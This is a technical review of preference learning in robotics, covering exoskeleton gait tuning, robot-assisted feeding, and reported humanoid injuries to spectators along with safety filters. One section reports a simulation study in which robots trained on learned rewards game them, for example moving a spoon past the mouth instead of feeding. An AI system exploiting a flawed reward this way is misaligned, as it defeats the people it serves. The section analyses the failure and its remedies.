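CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on gaits that look promising, so they learn little about what the wearer dislikes. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) set out to map preferences across the whole range of gaits. They varied step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch, which gave 10 × 7 × 5 × 5 = 1,750 gaits. Three able-bodied people labeled each gait they tried as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one. ROIAL picks the next gait whose label and comparison should reveal most about the wearer's utility function. It favors questions where its prediction is uncertain but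 the wearer should find the answer easy.

Mapping everything would mean exposing people to gaits that feel unsafe, so ROIAL tries to stay out of a "region of avoidance", the gaits a wearer would label very bad. It considers a gait only if

$$\hat f(x)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(x)>b_1,$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated utility, $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation and $b_1$ the boundary of that region. The team used $\lambda=0.45$ with people. If a gait's estimate is 0.1 below the boundary and its standard deviation is 0.3, the left side is still 0.035 above it, so the program may try the gait. A negative $\lambda$ would rule it out. The researchers accepted this risk because they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable, which depends on the gait being unpleasant rather than dangerous.

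After 30 walks, which covered less than 2% of the gaits, the maps showed that all three people strongly disliked the smallest values of pelvis roll and pitch. They disagreed about step length and duration. The two experienced users' answers depended most on pelvis roll and step duration, while the newcomer's depended most on pelvis pitch. With three people, this only hints that experience changes which gait parameters matter most to a user.

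In ten further trials, most of ROIAL's predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's. That is easy to achieve on a four-point scale, because always predicting "neutral" would miss by more than one category only when the wearer said "very bad". The validation also left out gaits that ROIAL predicted would be very bad. This spared the wearer from trying them, but it also meant the validation didn't test whether ROIAL was avoiding the right gaits.

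### What the prepared set guarantees

The gait library limits the harm a mistaken preference can do. If LineCoSpar's estimate of the wearer's preferences is entirely wrong, she ends up with a gait she dislikes, but engineers still computed that gait under their usual constraints. A motion generator that over-optimizes a learned reward lacks this limit because it can produce movements that nobody has checked.

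The guarantee comes from how the gaits are made. For each gait, the optimizer searches for joint trajectories that form a repeating cycle, return to that cycle after the impact of each footfall, and meet physical constraints such as a required foot height. According to a theorem that Tucker and colleagues cite, such a cycle gives stable, repeating walking if the exoskeleton's controller follows it properly. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model on level ground, so it does not cover a rug, a muscle spasm or a wearer who suddenly turns to look behind her. It also does not ensure comfort, since the library contains the gaits that all three ROIAL users strongly disliked.

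The library also limits what people can ask for. In the LineCoSpar trials, steps could be between 8 and 18 centimeters long. Wearer 1 settled on 8.4 centimeters and wearer 6 on 17.7, so each may have wanted a step length just outside the range.

All the people in these trials were able-bodied, so it is unknown how far the results apply to users with paralysis. The LineCoSpar paper predicts that people with paraplegia will have different preferences, and Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions require trials with them. Preferences may well differ because an able-bodied person can tense her legs to steady herself and feel her soles meet the floor, while someone who cannot do either may judge a gait by how it moves her trunk. She may also not notice a strap rubbing her skin. The algorithm could learn her preferences in the same way, but her report that a gait was comfortable would be weaker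 evidence that it was harmless. The balance formulas would also need to be tested again.

### Shorter searches

Newer studies try to learn preferences from fewer trials. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) used eWalk, a 5-kilogram device that assists the hips while the wearer does most of the walking. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons on a treadmill, walking for 20 seconds with each setting. The program chose the settings from 40 random patterns of assistance, each defined by the strength and timing of the forward and backward push. As with the gait library, the researchers limited the options in advance, keeping peak torque between 5 and 8 newton-meters so that every pattern would be comfortable.

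In a second round, participants compared their learned pattern with altered versions. Most chose the learned one, but four of the eight did not when the alteration changed how quickly the torque built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to this feature once the peak comes at the right time. Alternatively, the program may have learned the wrong value. Repeating the comparison would help distinguish these explanations, because a person with no preference should choose each version about half the time, while someone with a wrong setting should keep choosing the altered one.

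The reward in this study was a weighted sum of the six features, so for each feature it can represent a preference for higher or lower values, but not for a middle value. All eight people ended up with an early peak in the backward push, at around 11% of the walking cycle in a range from 10% to 20%. Since they all agreed, the preference for an early peak is probably real, but the best time could be below 10%.

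With a device that only assists, physical measurements are more informative than they were with Atalante. The participants tended to choose patterns in which the motors worked less against their own movement. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six parameters of another hip exoskeleton by preference alone. The resulting settings cut energy use by about 15% compared with walking unassisted. They report 90.7% validation accuracy after 20 iterations, but the wearer evaluates two settings in each iteration, so 20 iterations can mean more walks than LineCoSpar's 30.

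Starting with better candidates also saves trials. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025), people described how a small four-legged robot should move, for example as "playful". GPT-4 turned each description into four candidate settings for speed, body pitch and type of gait. The person watched and ranked the resulting motions, and the program fitted a final setting to the ranking. Ranking four candidates gives six pairwise comparisons, and the program gets more data by assuming that the ranking also holds for short segments of each motion.

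Eleven people who watched videos preferred this method's results to those of the alternatives 76% of the time, and five people who described and ranked behaviors in person did so 77% of the time. The alternatives included ranking four random candidates and using the language model without any ranking. Here too, the search stays inside a prepared set, because one controller trained in advance covers the whole range of settings. But these people watched a robot rather than wearing one. A language model may know much less about what makes a hip brace uncomfortable than about what "playful" looks like, and the study did not test this.

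### Fatigue and drift

The LineCoSpar session had 36 walks in about an hour, and the model gives an answer from the second walk the same weight as one from the last. If the wearer gets tired or used to the machine during the session, her answers may conflict even though each was right when she gave it. The algorithm can only treat the conflict as noise. The Caltech team left the problem of preferences that change over time to future work.

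In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (September 2026), Baek, Park and Kim measured how nine healthy adults' preferences changed with conditions. Six tried 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. At higher speeds, they preferred a stronger push that came earlier in the step. Six people, including three from the ankle study, lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton, sometimes after 15 or 30 unassisted curls meant to tire them. After more curls, they preferred stronger and earlier help. But the conditions with more curls always came later in the session, so Baek and colleagues could not separate the effect of fatigue from that of practice or boredom.

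They also tested whether answers from one condition can help estimate preferences in another. Their model shares information between similar conditions, such as neighboring speeds. With five ankle settings per speed, its estimates correlated at 0.72 with maps based on all the answers, compared with 0.64 for separate models of each speed. The separate models would have needed about eight settings per speed to do as well. But in simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing made the estimates worse. Old answers are therefore useful only while the wearer's preferences remain similar to what they were when she gave them.

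Testing may change what people like. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong pushes at the wrong moment put some participants off strong pushes in general. If so, trying an unpleasant gait early may help create a dislike that the program then learns as the wearer's preference.

### Averaging people who disagree

A single gait based on wearers' average preferences would suit some of them much better than others. In the LineCoSpar trials, the average preferred step was 13.7 centimeters long. That is almost exactly right for wearers 2 and 3, but 5 centimeters too long for wearer 1 and 4 centimeters too short for wearer 6. These are large differences because the range of step lengths was only 10 centimeters wide.

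Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one controller for everyone and one for each person. They point out that US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons in medical use, so a separate learned controller for every patient would be hard to approve. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one controller per group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best fits their "good" and "bad" labels, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, then repeats both steps. Users outside a group still get a small weight when its model is trained, which reduces overfitting when the group has few members.

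Atalante's gait library is another way to address the regulatory problem. Engineers apply the same constraints to every gait in advance, so in principle they could validate the range of gaits once and still give each wearer her own.

How well a compromise gait works depends on how we combine the wearers' satisfaction scores. In a hypothetical example, gait A scores 0.9 out of 1 with five wearers and 0.2 with the sixth, while gait B scores 0.75 with all six. Gait A has the higher average, about 0.78, but gait B is better for the least satisfied wearer.

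| Measure | Gait A | Gait B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Least satisfied wearer | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A is better on average, but B is better on the other two measures. Kim and colleagues report versions of all three, using the worst-off 30% of users for the last. With three or five groups, PREC consistently scored higher than either a single shared controller or fully individual controllers, which had too few labels to learn from. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

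The 30 users in these tests were programs, not people, that scored simulated walkers on qualities such as posture and energy efficiency. Their scores were easier to combine than real wearers' preferences would be, because all the programs used the same scale from 0 to 1. Real wearers' comparisons don't show whether wearer 5 dislikes a dynamic gait more than wearer 1 likes it. The geometric mean partly avoids this problem, since multiplying one person's scores by a constant doesn't change which gait ranks highest, but someone still has to decide what counts as zero.

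## A robot arm that feeds a person: comfort, autonomy and misread preferences

An exoskeleton wearer can find a gait she likes in about an hour. Someone who eats with a robot arm's help repeats the same movement 20 or 30 times in a meal, and may want it done differently when a friend joins her. She may also care about things that can't be specified in a trajectory, such as who decides when the next bite comes.

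### From the plate to the mouth and back

For each bite, the arm picks up a piece of food, approaches the face, delivers the food and withdraws. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a system built around a Kinova JACO arm that holds a fork with a force sensor. The arm first moves a camera above the plate. The user taps a piece of food on the live picture, an image model outlines it, and the program chooses one of seven ways to spear it. The arm then waits at a resting position until the user asks for the bite. It moves to where the camera can see the user's face and brings the fork straight to the mouth. It stops if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton on the way, a fifth of GentleHumanoid's lowest force cap.

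When the robot picks up food, people mostly want it to be quick and to succeed. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked ten people with mobility impairments how often they would accept failure from an automatic system. On average, they answered about 30% of pick-ups and 25% of transfers to the mouth.

Users disagree about how the arm should approach them. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until it was close to the head. Another, who has a tracheostomy, has to eat slowly. A third worried that the robot would try to feed someone who had just turned to look elsewhere.

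Someone who can lean forward can take food from a fork held outside her mouth, but someone who cannot move her neck needs the fork to go inside. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) controls the fork's entry and exit separately. It notes that when a utensil is fixed directly to the arm, just tilting it can require large arm movements that users find jarring. In a workshop paper, Srinivasa and others at the University of Washington suggest that a spoon may feel safer than a fork because it has no sharp tines, but it spills more easily if the arm is unsteady.

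### Two costs for one carrot

Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, turned two of these wishes into formulas. The efficiency cost is low when most of the food ends up in the mouth:

$$\mathcal{J}_E=\left(\frac{V_f}{V_i}\right)^{1/3}.$$

$V_i$ is the volume of the piece and $V_f$ the volume left outside after the bite. If half a carrot stays outside, the cost is 0.79, and if a tenth does, it is 0.46. The comfort cost applies to every visible part of the arm, fork and food:

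$$\mathcal{J}_C=1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{x^{\top}\Sigma\,x}{z^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the part's distance in front of the face, and $x$ is its offset from a line pointing straight out of the mouth. $\Sigma$ penalizes offsets above the mouth more than offsets below it, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the cost rises. Suppose a part of the gripper is 20 centimeters from the face and $\alpha$ times the fraction is 1, so the cost is 0.63. With the same offset at 40 centimeters, the cost would be 0.22. The acceptable space for the arm is therefore a cone that narrows toward the mouth.

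A planner adds both costs to the length of the path. The two costs often conflict, so the researchers chose weights that kept both fairly low in simulation. Six people then ate carrots from the fork, which held them at four different angles. They rated the combined method significantly better than a fixed final position on comfort and ease of biting. They also ranked it significantly above a planner that considered only comfort.

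The comfort formula reflected some of people's real reactions, because they tended to pull back when the arm came from above and lean in when it came from below. But the path it rated most comfortable could leave the food where it was hard to bite. The formula also doesn't cover how the fork feels inside the mouth. Because of pandemic restrictions, none of the six participants had a disability. They could all pull away from the fork, which many intended users cannot do.

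### Which decisions to automate

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their ten participants eat pieces of fruit in a laboratory, first alone and then with a caregiver who was also eating. Participants chose a fruit either by voice, through Amazon's Alexa, or on a web page, and the robot then fed it to them automatically. When they ate alone, they rated voice significantly higher than the web page on most questions, but in company they rated the web page higher on most. One man said that the voice system interrupted conversation, though another liked being able to tell the robot what he wanted and go on talking.

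In a second experiment, participants ate alone and used the web page. In the version with the least automation, they decided how the fork should spear the food, and when and at what angle it should arrive. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that more autonomy is not always better.

Ten people are too few to show that users have no preference, and an average can hide opposite preferences. One participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. In the interviews by Jenamani and colleagues, someone else said that pressing a switch and then waiting felt like losing control. The experiment also favored manual choices, because the researchers tuned the robot so that either way of spearing the food would work but deliberately added errors to some automated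 trials.

Controlling every movement manually is hardly practical. One participant, who had used a similar arm without automation, estimated that bringing one piece of fruit to his mouth that way would take 45 minutes. Trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

### Ten meals in one home

Nanavati and colleagues developed their feeding system with two men with quadriplegia, who were also co-authors. One of these men and five other people first used it to eat meals of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The robot picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. The co-author and four of the five other participants felt confident that they would remain safe. Grades on a standard usability scale ranged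 from A+ to F, with the F coming from a man who can already feed himself with his own technique.

The co-author then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He started each meal by adjusting where the arm would pause, because his laptop, mouth joystick and emergency button left the arm little room. The program detected faces unreliably in some lighting, and he did not want the fork to approach his eyes on its own. Steering the arm himself took many commands, so he moved its resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, a solution the researchers had not anticipated.

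However he adjusted the settings, the robot still approached at eye level, though he would have preferred it to come from below. Belkhale and colleagues had designed their comfort cost to discourage such approaches.

He found the robot useful at dinner, whether he was watching television, eating with a caregiver or letting the caregiver do laundry. He could not work while he ate, because he had to watch the robot and couldn't dictate text while chewing. The robot worked well for pizza, but he would not have used it for ramen. On rushed mornings, his caregivers preferred to feed him themselves. Ratings collected only at dinner would therefore be a poor guide to what he wanted at breakfast, even if the arm followed the same path.

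### Company and energy

Jenamani and colleagues let people change the robot's settings in plain language. Their interviews produced 46 types of request, of which the system can handle 36. GPT-4o converts a request such as "Feed me as fast as you can" into changes to named settings. The program then checks each value against a permitted range. It can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture and a retreat to a safe position. These restrictions limit the harm a misunderstood preference can do, as Atalante's gait library does.

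Two co-authors with disabilities each had three meals with the system at home. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Experimenters had to intervene 18 times, mostly because of a damaged marker and network faults.

Even when eating with others, the two users wanted different things. The first asked the arm to retreat after every bite because it blocked the view of a companion sitting to one side. The second sat across the table from a companion and sometimes forgot that the robot was there. The robot normally brings food when the user's mouth opens. The second user worried that talking would trigger it and created a new signal that required holding the mouth open. The first user kept the original signal after finding that it required a much wider opening than talking did.

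*WAFFLE* (2025) compared three ways of timing bites: waiting for a fixed interval, waiting for an open mouth, and using wearable sensors to detect chewing. The table shows how many of 15 people considered each method's timing appropriate.

| Timing method | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 8 | 13 |
| Open mouth | 15 | 11 |
| Wearable sensors | 15 | 13 |

The fixed interval was the least popular method when people ate alone but tied for the most popular when they ate with others. With only 15 people, the differences between methods at shared meals could be due to chance. Still, a designer who tested only solitary meals would have rejected the fixed interval. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) likewise argues that a robot used at a shared table has to fit the flow of conversation and the behavior of the group.

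People interviewed for *FEAST* said that how they wanted to control the robot would also depend on their energy during the day, and would change over the years as their condition progressed. The study's six home meals were too few to test either effect.

The language model sometimes misinterpreted requests. When the first co-author asked to use a button to signal the end of a sip, the program applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper too. The co-author found the error by asking the system for its current settings, then gave a more precise instruction. This was possible because each setting has a name and a readable value.

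### A reward that sends the spoon past the mouth

These feeding systems either follow fixed formulas or let people choose settings, and do not train a reward model on preference pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested what can go wrong with such training, using simulations in which a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

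The researchers generated the preferences from a known formula for each task, the "true reward", rather than asking people. For feeding, the formula rewards bringing the spoon to the mouth and getting food inside, and penalizes spilled food and excessive force. They trained an expert robot on this formula, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce both good and bad attempts. The largest dataset contained 324 attempts, and comparing each with every other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the attempt with the higher true reward was labeled as preferred.

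The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs in the usual way and tested it on 1,770 pairs formed from 60 other attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new robot to maximize this reward, and counted how often it completed the task.

| Task | Training pairs | Agreement on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
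| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With the most data, the reward model for scratching correctly identified the preferred movement in nearly 93% of new pairs, yet the robot trained on it almost never scratched the itch. The fault lay in the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning. In feeding, the learned reward gave the poorly performing robot an average score of 277 and the successful one only 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. The poorly performing robot had found movements that the reward model wrongly scored higher than feeding the person.

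The feeding error came from confusing a distance with a direction. In almost all the training attempts, the spoon stayed in front of the face, so moving it forward brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favor forward movement, even past the mouth. A simplified example shows the difference, with the true score falling by one point for every centimeter between spoon and mouth:

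| Position of the spoon | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm past it, toward the back of the head | −15 | 15 |

If 98 of 100 test pairs contain only movements in front of the mouth, the learned score ranks all 98 correctly. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this score, which is highest for movements that the test pairs hardly covered. Tien and colleagues found that their robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. A real feeding robot's force limit might stop such a movement, but the person would still not be fed.

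### Hidden food and mistaken labels

A reward model can also fail because it lacks information. When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97.3% of the time. This is far above the 60.3% in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger reward network. A larger network steadily improved results only for feeding with the largest dataset. It was hard to tell from the original model's 97.6% agreement that it needed a larger network.

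Irrelevant measurements can also mislead a reward model. In Reacher, a simpler task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. High joint speeds happened to accompany slightly better scores in the training data, so the trained arm folded up and spun. Hiding the irrelevant measurements from the reward model improved performance greatly. Hiding measurements did not help with feeding, where the model needed the measurement it misread, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

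To scratch an itch, the tool has to touch it, move far enough from its previous point of contact and stay below a force limit. The model had all these measurements but did not learn how to combine them. It rewarded movement in two joints, so the robot twirled the end of its arm near the itch. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a direct signal of whether a scratch had occurred.

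Label errors made the problem worse but no easier to detect. Robots trained on labels with either of two kinds of simulated human inconsistency performed much worse than robots trained on perfect labels, although their reward models predicted the preferences in new pairs correctly at least as often. In one test, this happened with fewer than 3% of the labels wrong.

### Remedies and checks

Tien and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first penalized the robot for entering situations unlike those in the training data, as judged by a separate network. The robot exploited that network's errors too, and performed worse than before. They then repeatedly collected ten attempts from the latest robot, added correctly labeled comparisons that included those attempts, and retrained the reward model and the robot. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences well, but the robot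 still performed poorly. The researchers call this test preliminary, so it does not rule out better ways of collecting new comparisons.

The changes that helped most, removing irrelevant measurements and adding the scratch signal, depend on someone knowing what matters in the task. The researchers suggest asking people which features are relevant. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem in preference data collected in advance. It gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right rather than get the coin. For a feeding robot, one precaution would be to include attempts in the data that overshoot the mouth or approach a turned head, and to label them as bad.

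Such failures can happen even when every label is correct, but these experiments don't show how common they are with human labels or with other training methods such as DPO. They do show that a reward model's agreement with held-out pairs doesn't guarantee that it will produce good motion, because those pairs come from the same kinds of movement as the training pairs, and training the robot changes how it moves. Similarly, MotionCritic's score kept rising for a time after its generator had begun to follow instructions less well.

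Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one can still mislead if the comparison uses only the training movements. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the two rewards, with zero meaning they are equivalent. On the training movements, the model trained with noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the model trained with perfect labels (0.165). On movements reached during reinforcement learning, the model trained with noisy labels was farther from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130).

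A more useful check is to run the newly trained robot in a simulator and record bites eaten, food spilled and forces on the face, including when the person turns her head. Developers can also have the reward model score a movement already known to work. If a new movement that spills the food scores higher, the reward model is wrong. No simulator can measure comfort, so people who need help with eating would have to try the trained arm themselves, both alone and in company, with a stop button within reach.

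## Humanoids that struck children at shows, and the safety rules being written

Spectators at a robot show cannot change the robot's settings or press a stop button, as a person who eats with a robot arm can. On June 1, 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang in northwest China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. News outlets have reported several similar injuries in China since late 2025. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for robots that balance, but the draft does not cover public shows.

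### Four injuries and what remains unconfirmed

| Date and place | What happened | Reported injury | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang | A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face | Four lost teeth, three stitches | None |
| February 2026, shopping mall in Chengdu | A robot about 1.6 meters tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator | Soft-tissue bruising | None |
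| March 21, 2026, Shaanxi province | A dancing robot's arm hit a boy in the face | Not serious, by one account | Cordon |
| June 1, 2026, amusement park in Urumqi | A robot's spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen | Not serious | None |

A video shows the June kick, but accounts differ on how the boy ended up within the robot's reach. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) cites a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap that he leaned in close during the spin. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children before kicking one of them, which would mean that its own routine brought it close to the audience.

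The robot was probably a Unitree G1. Chinese outlets identified it as one, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* calls this "likely". Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes a programmed routine at a Children's Day event and cites the organizers, who said the boy did not need hospital treatment. His parents said staff were operating the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. TechRadar notes that show robots usually combine remote control with stored moves, so both descriptions could be true. According to *Incident 1536*, nobody has established the exact cause of the kick, and no account establishes whether a learned motion generator produced it. The parents went to the police, and TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports criticism of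 the park for not apologizing.

The location of the March incident is less certain. NDTV (2026) places it in Shaanxi, as does the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Lim names Shanxi, the neighboring province, whose name differs in Chinese only by a tone. Lim also places the incident at a festival, while the OECD entry places it in a shopping mall. Shaanxi seems more likely, but the type of venue is unconfirmed. NDTV calls the robot a presumed G1 and reports that it continued its programmed routine while its handlers pulled it away.

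The Xiangyang case has the clearest explanation and the worst injury. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China News Weekly], 2026) reports that the museum blamed the robot's operator for misjudging the safe distance and giving a wrong command. The operating company confirmed that the robot came from Unitree. A museum official said the operator was still in training, and the girl's family asked several times for training records but received none. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reports that the family and the museum's operator later settled.

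Nobody has published a measurement of how hard the robot kicked in June. Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons, without a source. The collision formula from Zanella and colleagues, $F=v\sqrt{km}$, suggests Lim's figure may be too low. If the moving part of the leg has an effective mass of 2 kilograms and the abdomen a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, a foot moving at 3 meters per second would produce a peak force of 424 newtons. A peak of 100 newtons would require a speed of only 0.7 meters per second, about half normal walking pace.

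### A well-executed kick

Prada (2026) writes in a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers describe the robot as functioning "as intended." The article neither names nor quotes an engineer, so the phrase can't be treated as an explanation from Unitree or the park, though it may be technically accurate.

MotionPercept's viewers and the simulators in RLPF and PhysMoDPO would not reject such a kick, because they evaluate a body moving alone. The motion could be realistic, feasible and faithful to the instruction and still hurt the boy.

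A kick that is acceptable on an empty stage can become dangerous within a second if a child approaches the robot. A reward model scores the kick the same in both cases unless its input includes where people are standing. Developers could add those positions and collect new preference pairs. Training on these pairs would make a dangerous kick less likely, but a generator that samples at random could still produce one.

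Making a robot's motion more legible, so that people can anticipate it, would not necessarily help. NDTV reports one online viewer's impression that the boy in March saw the arm coming but could not get out of the way. Mechanical compliance would not prevent the blow, because the arm yields only on contact.

### Distance, speed and somebody watching

The robot or its operator had to know the boy was there to avoid him. The whole-body controllers described earlier receive no information about bystanders. A G1 carries a depth camera and a laser scanner, but a stored routine can run without using them. A spinning robot also turns its camera away from part of the audience, and a small child may be hidden behind someone else.

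Detection then has to happen early enough. Suppose a child runs toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, a walking speed that machine-safety standards commonly assume for adults. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect the child and 0.5 seconds to stop, while its body drifts toward the audience at up to 0.5 meters per second. Its leg reaches 0.7 meters. The minimum separation is

$$(1.6+0.5)\times(0.2+0.5)+0.7=2.17\ \text{meters}.$$

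A rope one meter from the robot would therefore not be enough, even with working sensors. In March, the robot danced inside a cordon and its arm still reached a boy standing nearby. A cordon has to leave room for the robot's full reach, its drift across the floor and the distance a spectator might cover before the robot stops.

Slowing the robot would shorten its stopping distance and soften any impact. But slowing a spinning kick changes the motion, and the robot might not be able to keep its balance. A show could instead allow fast moves only when the area is clear. The manager of one amusement park told China News Weekly that staff there move the crowd back before large movements. The park also forbids large, fast movements while the robot is interacting with children, and every performance has an operator and a safety attendant.

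### A filter between the generator and the motors

A safety filter applies the same rule automatically. It compares each command from the generator or controller with the current positions of people, and changes the command if it would bring the robot too close. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. If $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and $u_{\mathrm{gen}}$ the command the generator asks for, the filter sends the motors

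$$u^*=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\mathrm{gen}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the original. The second limits how quickly $h$ may fall. This limit shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the boundary, so $h$ never becomes negative if the robot follows the filtered command. The constant $\alpha$ sets how late the filter may start to brake.

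For a kick, let $h$ be the distance between the foot and the nearest child, minus a buffer of 0.5 meters. If $\alpha=2$ per second and the child is standing still, the foot may approach at no more than $2h$ meters per second. If the child is walking toward the foot at 0.8 meters per second, the filter lowers the limit to $2h-0.8$ meters per second.

| Distance from foot to child | $h$ | Speed limit, child standing still | Speed limit, child approaching |
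|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | −0.8 m/s |

If the generator outputs a foot speed of 2.5 meters per second, the filter doesn't change it when a motionless child is 2 meters away, but reduces it to 1 meter per second when the child is 1 meter away. A negative limit means the foot has to move away from the child.

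This calculation assumes that the foot can change speed instantly. Suppose a child appears 0.7 meters from a foot already moving at 2.5 meters per second, and the motors can slow it by 10 meters per second every second. The foot travels another 31 centimeters and stops inside the buffer, 39 centimeters from the child. But if the camera and software take 0.2 seconds to register the child, the foot travels half a meter before it begins to brake and hits the child at 1.5 meters per second. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the sensing and the accuracy of the robot model.

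A humanoid stands on one foot while it kicks, so stopping its raised leg suddenly can tip it over. The filter therefore needs a second constraint to preserve balance. Sometimes no command will satisfy both constraints, so the designers must decide in advance which one to relax.

So far, tests on humanoids have mostly used easier movements. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) added a filter of this kind to a learned walking controller on a real G1. Because a learned controller does not follow commands exactly, they trained a model on recordings of how the robot responded to them. The filter then kept the probability of breaking the distance constraint low, and the controller did not have to be retrained. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using its own sensors. *CBF-RL* (2025), by members of the same group, applied the filter during training instead, and the resulting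 controller avoided obstacles and climbed stairs on a G1 without a filter at run time.

Both results concern where the robot walks. Steering around an obstacle is slower and simpler than stopping a foot mid-kick, and a child at a show, unlike an obstacle, may run forward to get a better view. Removing the filter at run time also removes an independent check, which would matter most if the training had missed a situation.

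### Why switching off is not a safe stop

Cutting the power and applying the brakes usually makes a factory arm bolted to the floor safe, but a humanoid without power falls. ISO's new draft defines the robots it covers as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

The single-mass balance model from the exoskeleton trials shows how quickly a robot can fall. If its center of mass is 70 centimeters high and 2 centimeters ahead of its point of support, the offset grows to about 7 centimeters in half a second and 42 centimeters in one second. A real robot may fall faster because its unpowered knees fold, while the model keeps the body at a constant height. Locking the joints does not prevent a fall either, because a robot frozen mid-kick also topples.

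An operator who cuts the power to stop a kick when a child steps forward could make the robot fall, and the fall can be more dangerous than the kick. A 35-kilogram G1 releases about 206 joules when its center of mass drops by 60 centimeters, while the 2-kilogram leg part in the example above carries 9 joules at 3 meters per second.

A controller that keeps running after a fall creates another hazard. Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in 2026, then thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose. A likely explanation is that the controller was still tracking a reference motion that made no sense for a robot on the ground. A humanoid therefore needs a separate way to stop after it has fallen, when cutting power will no longer make it fall.

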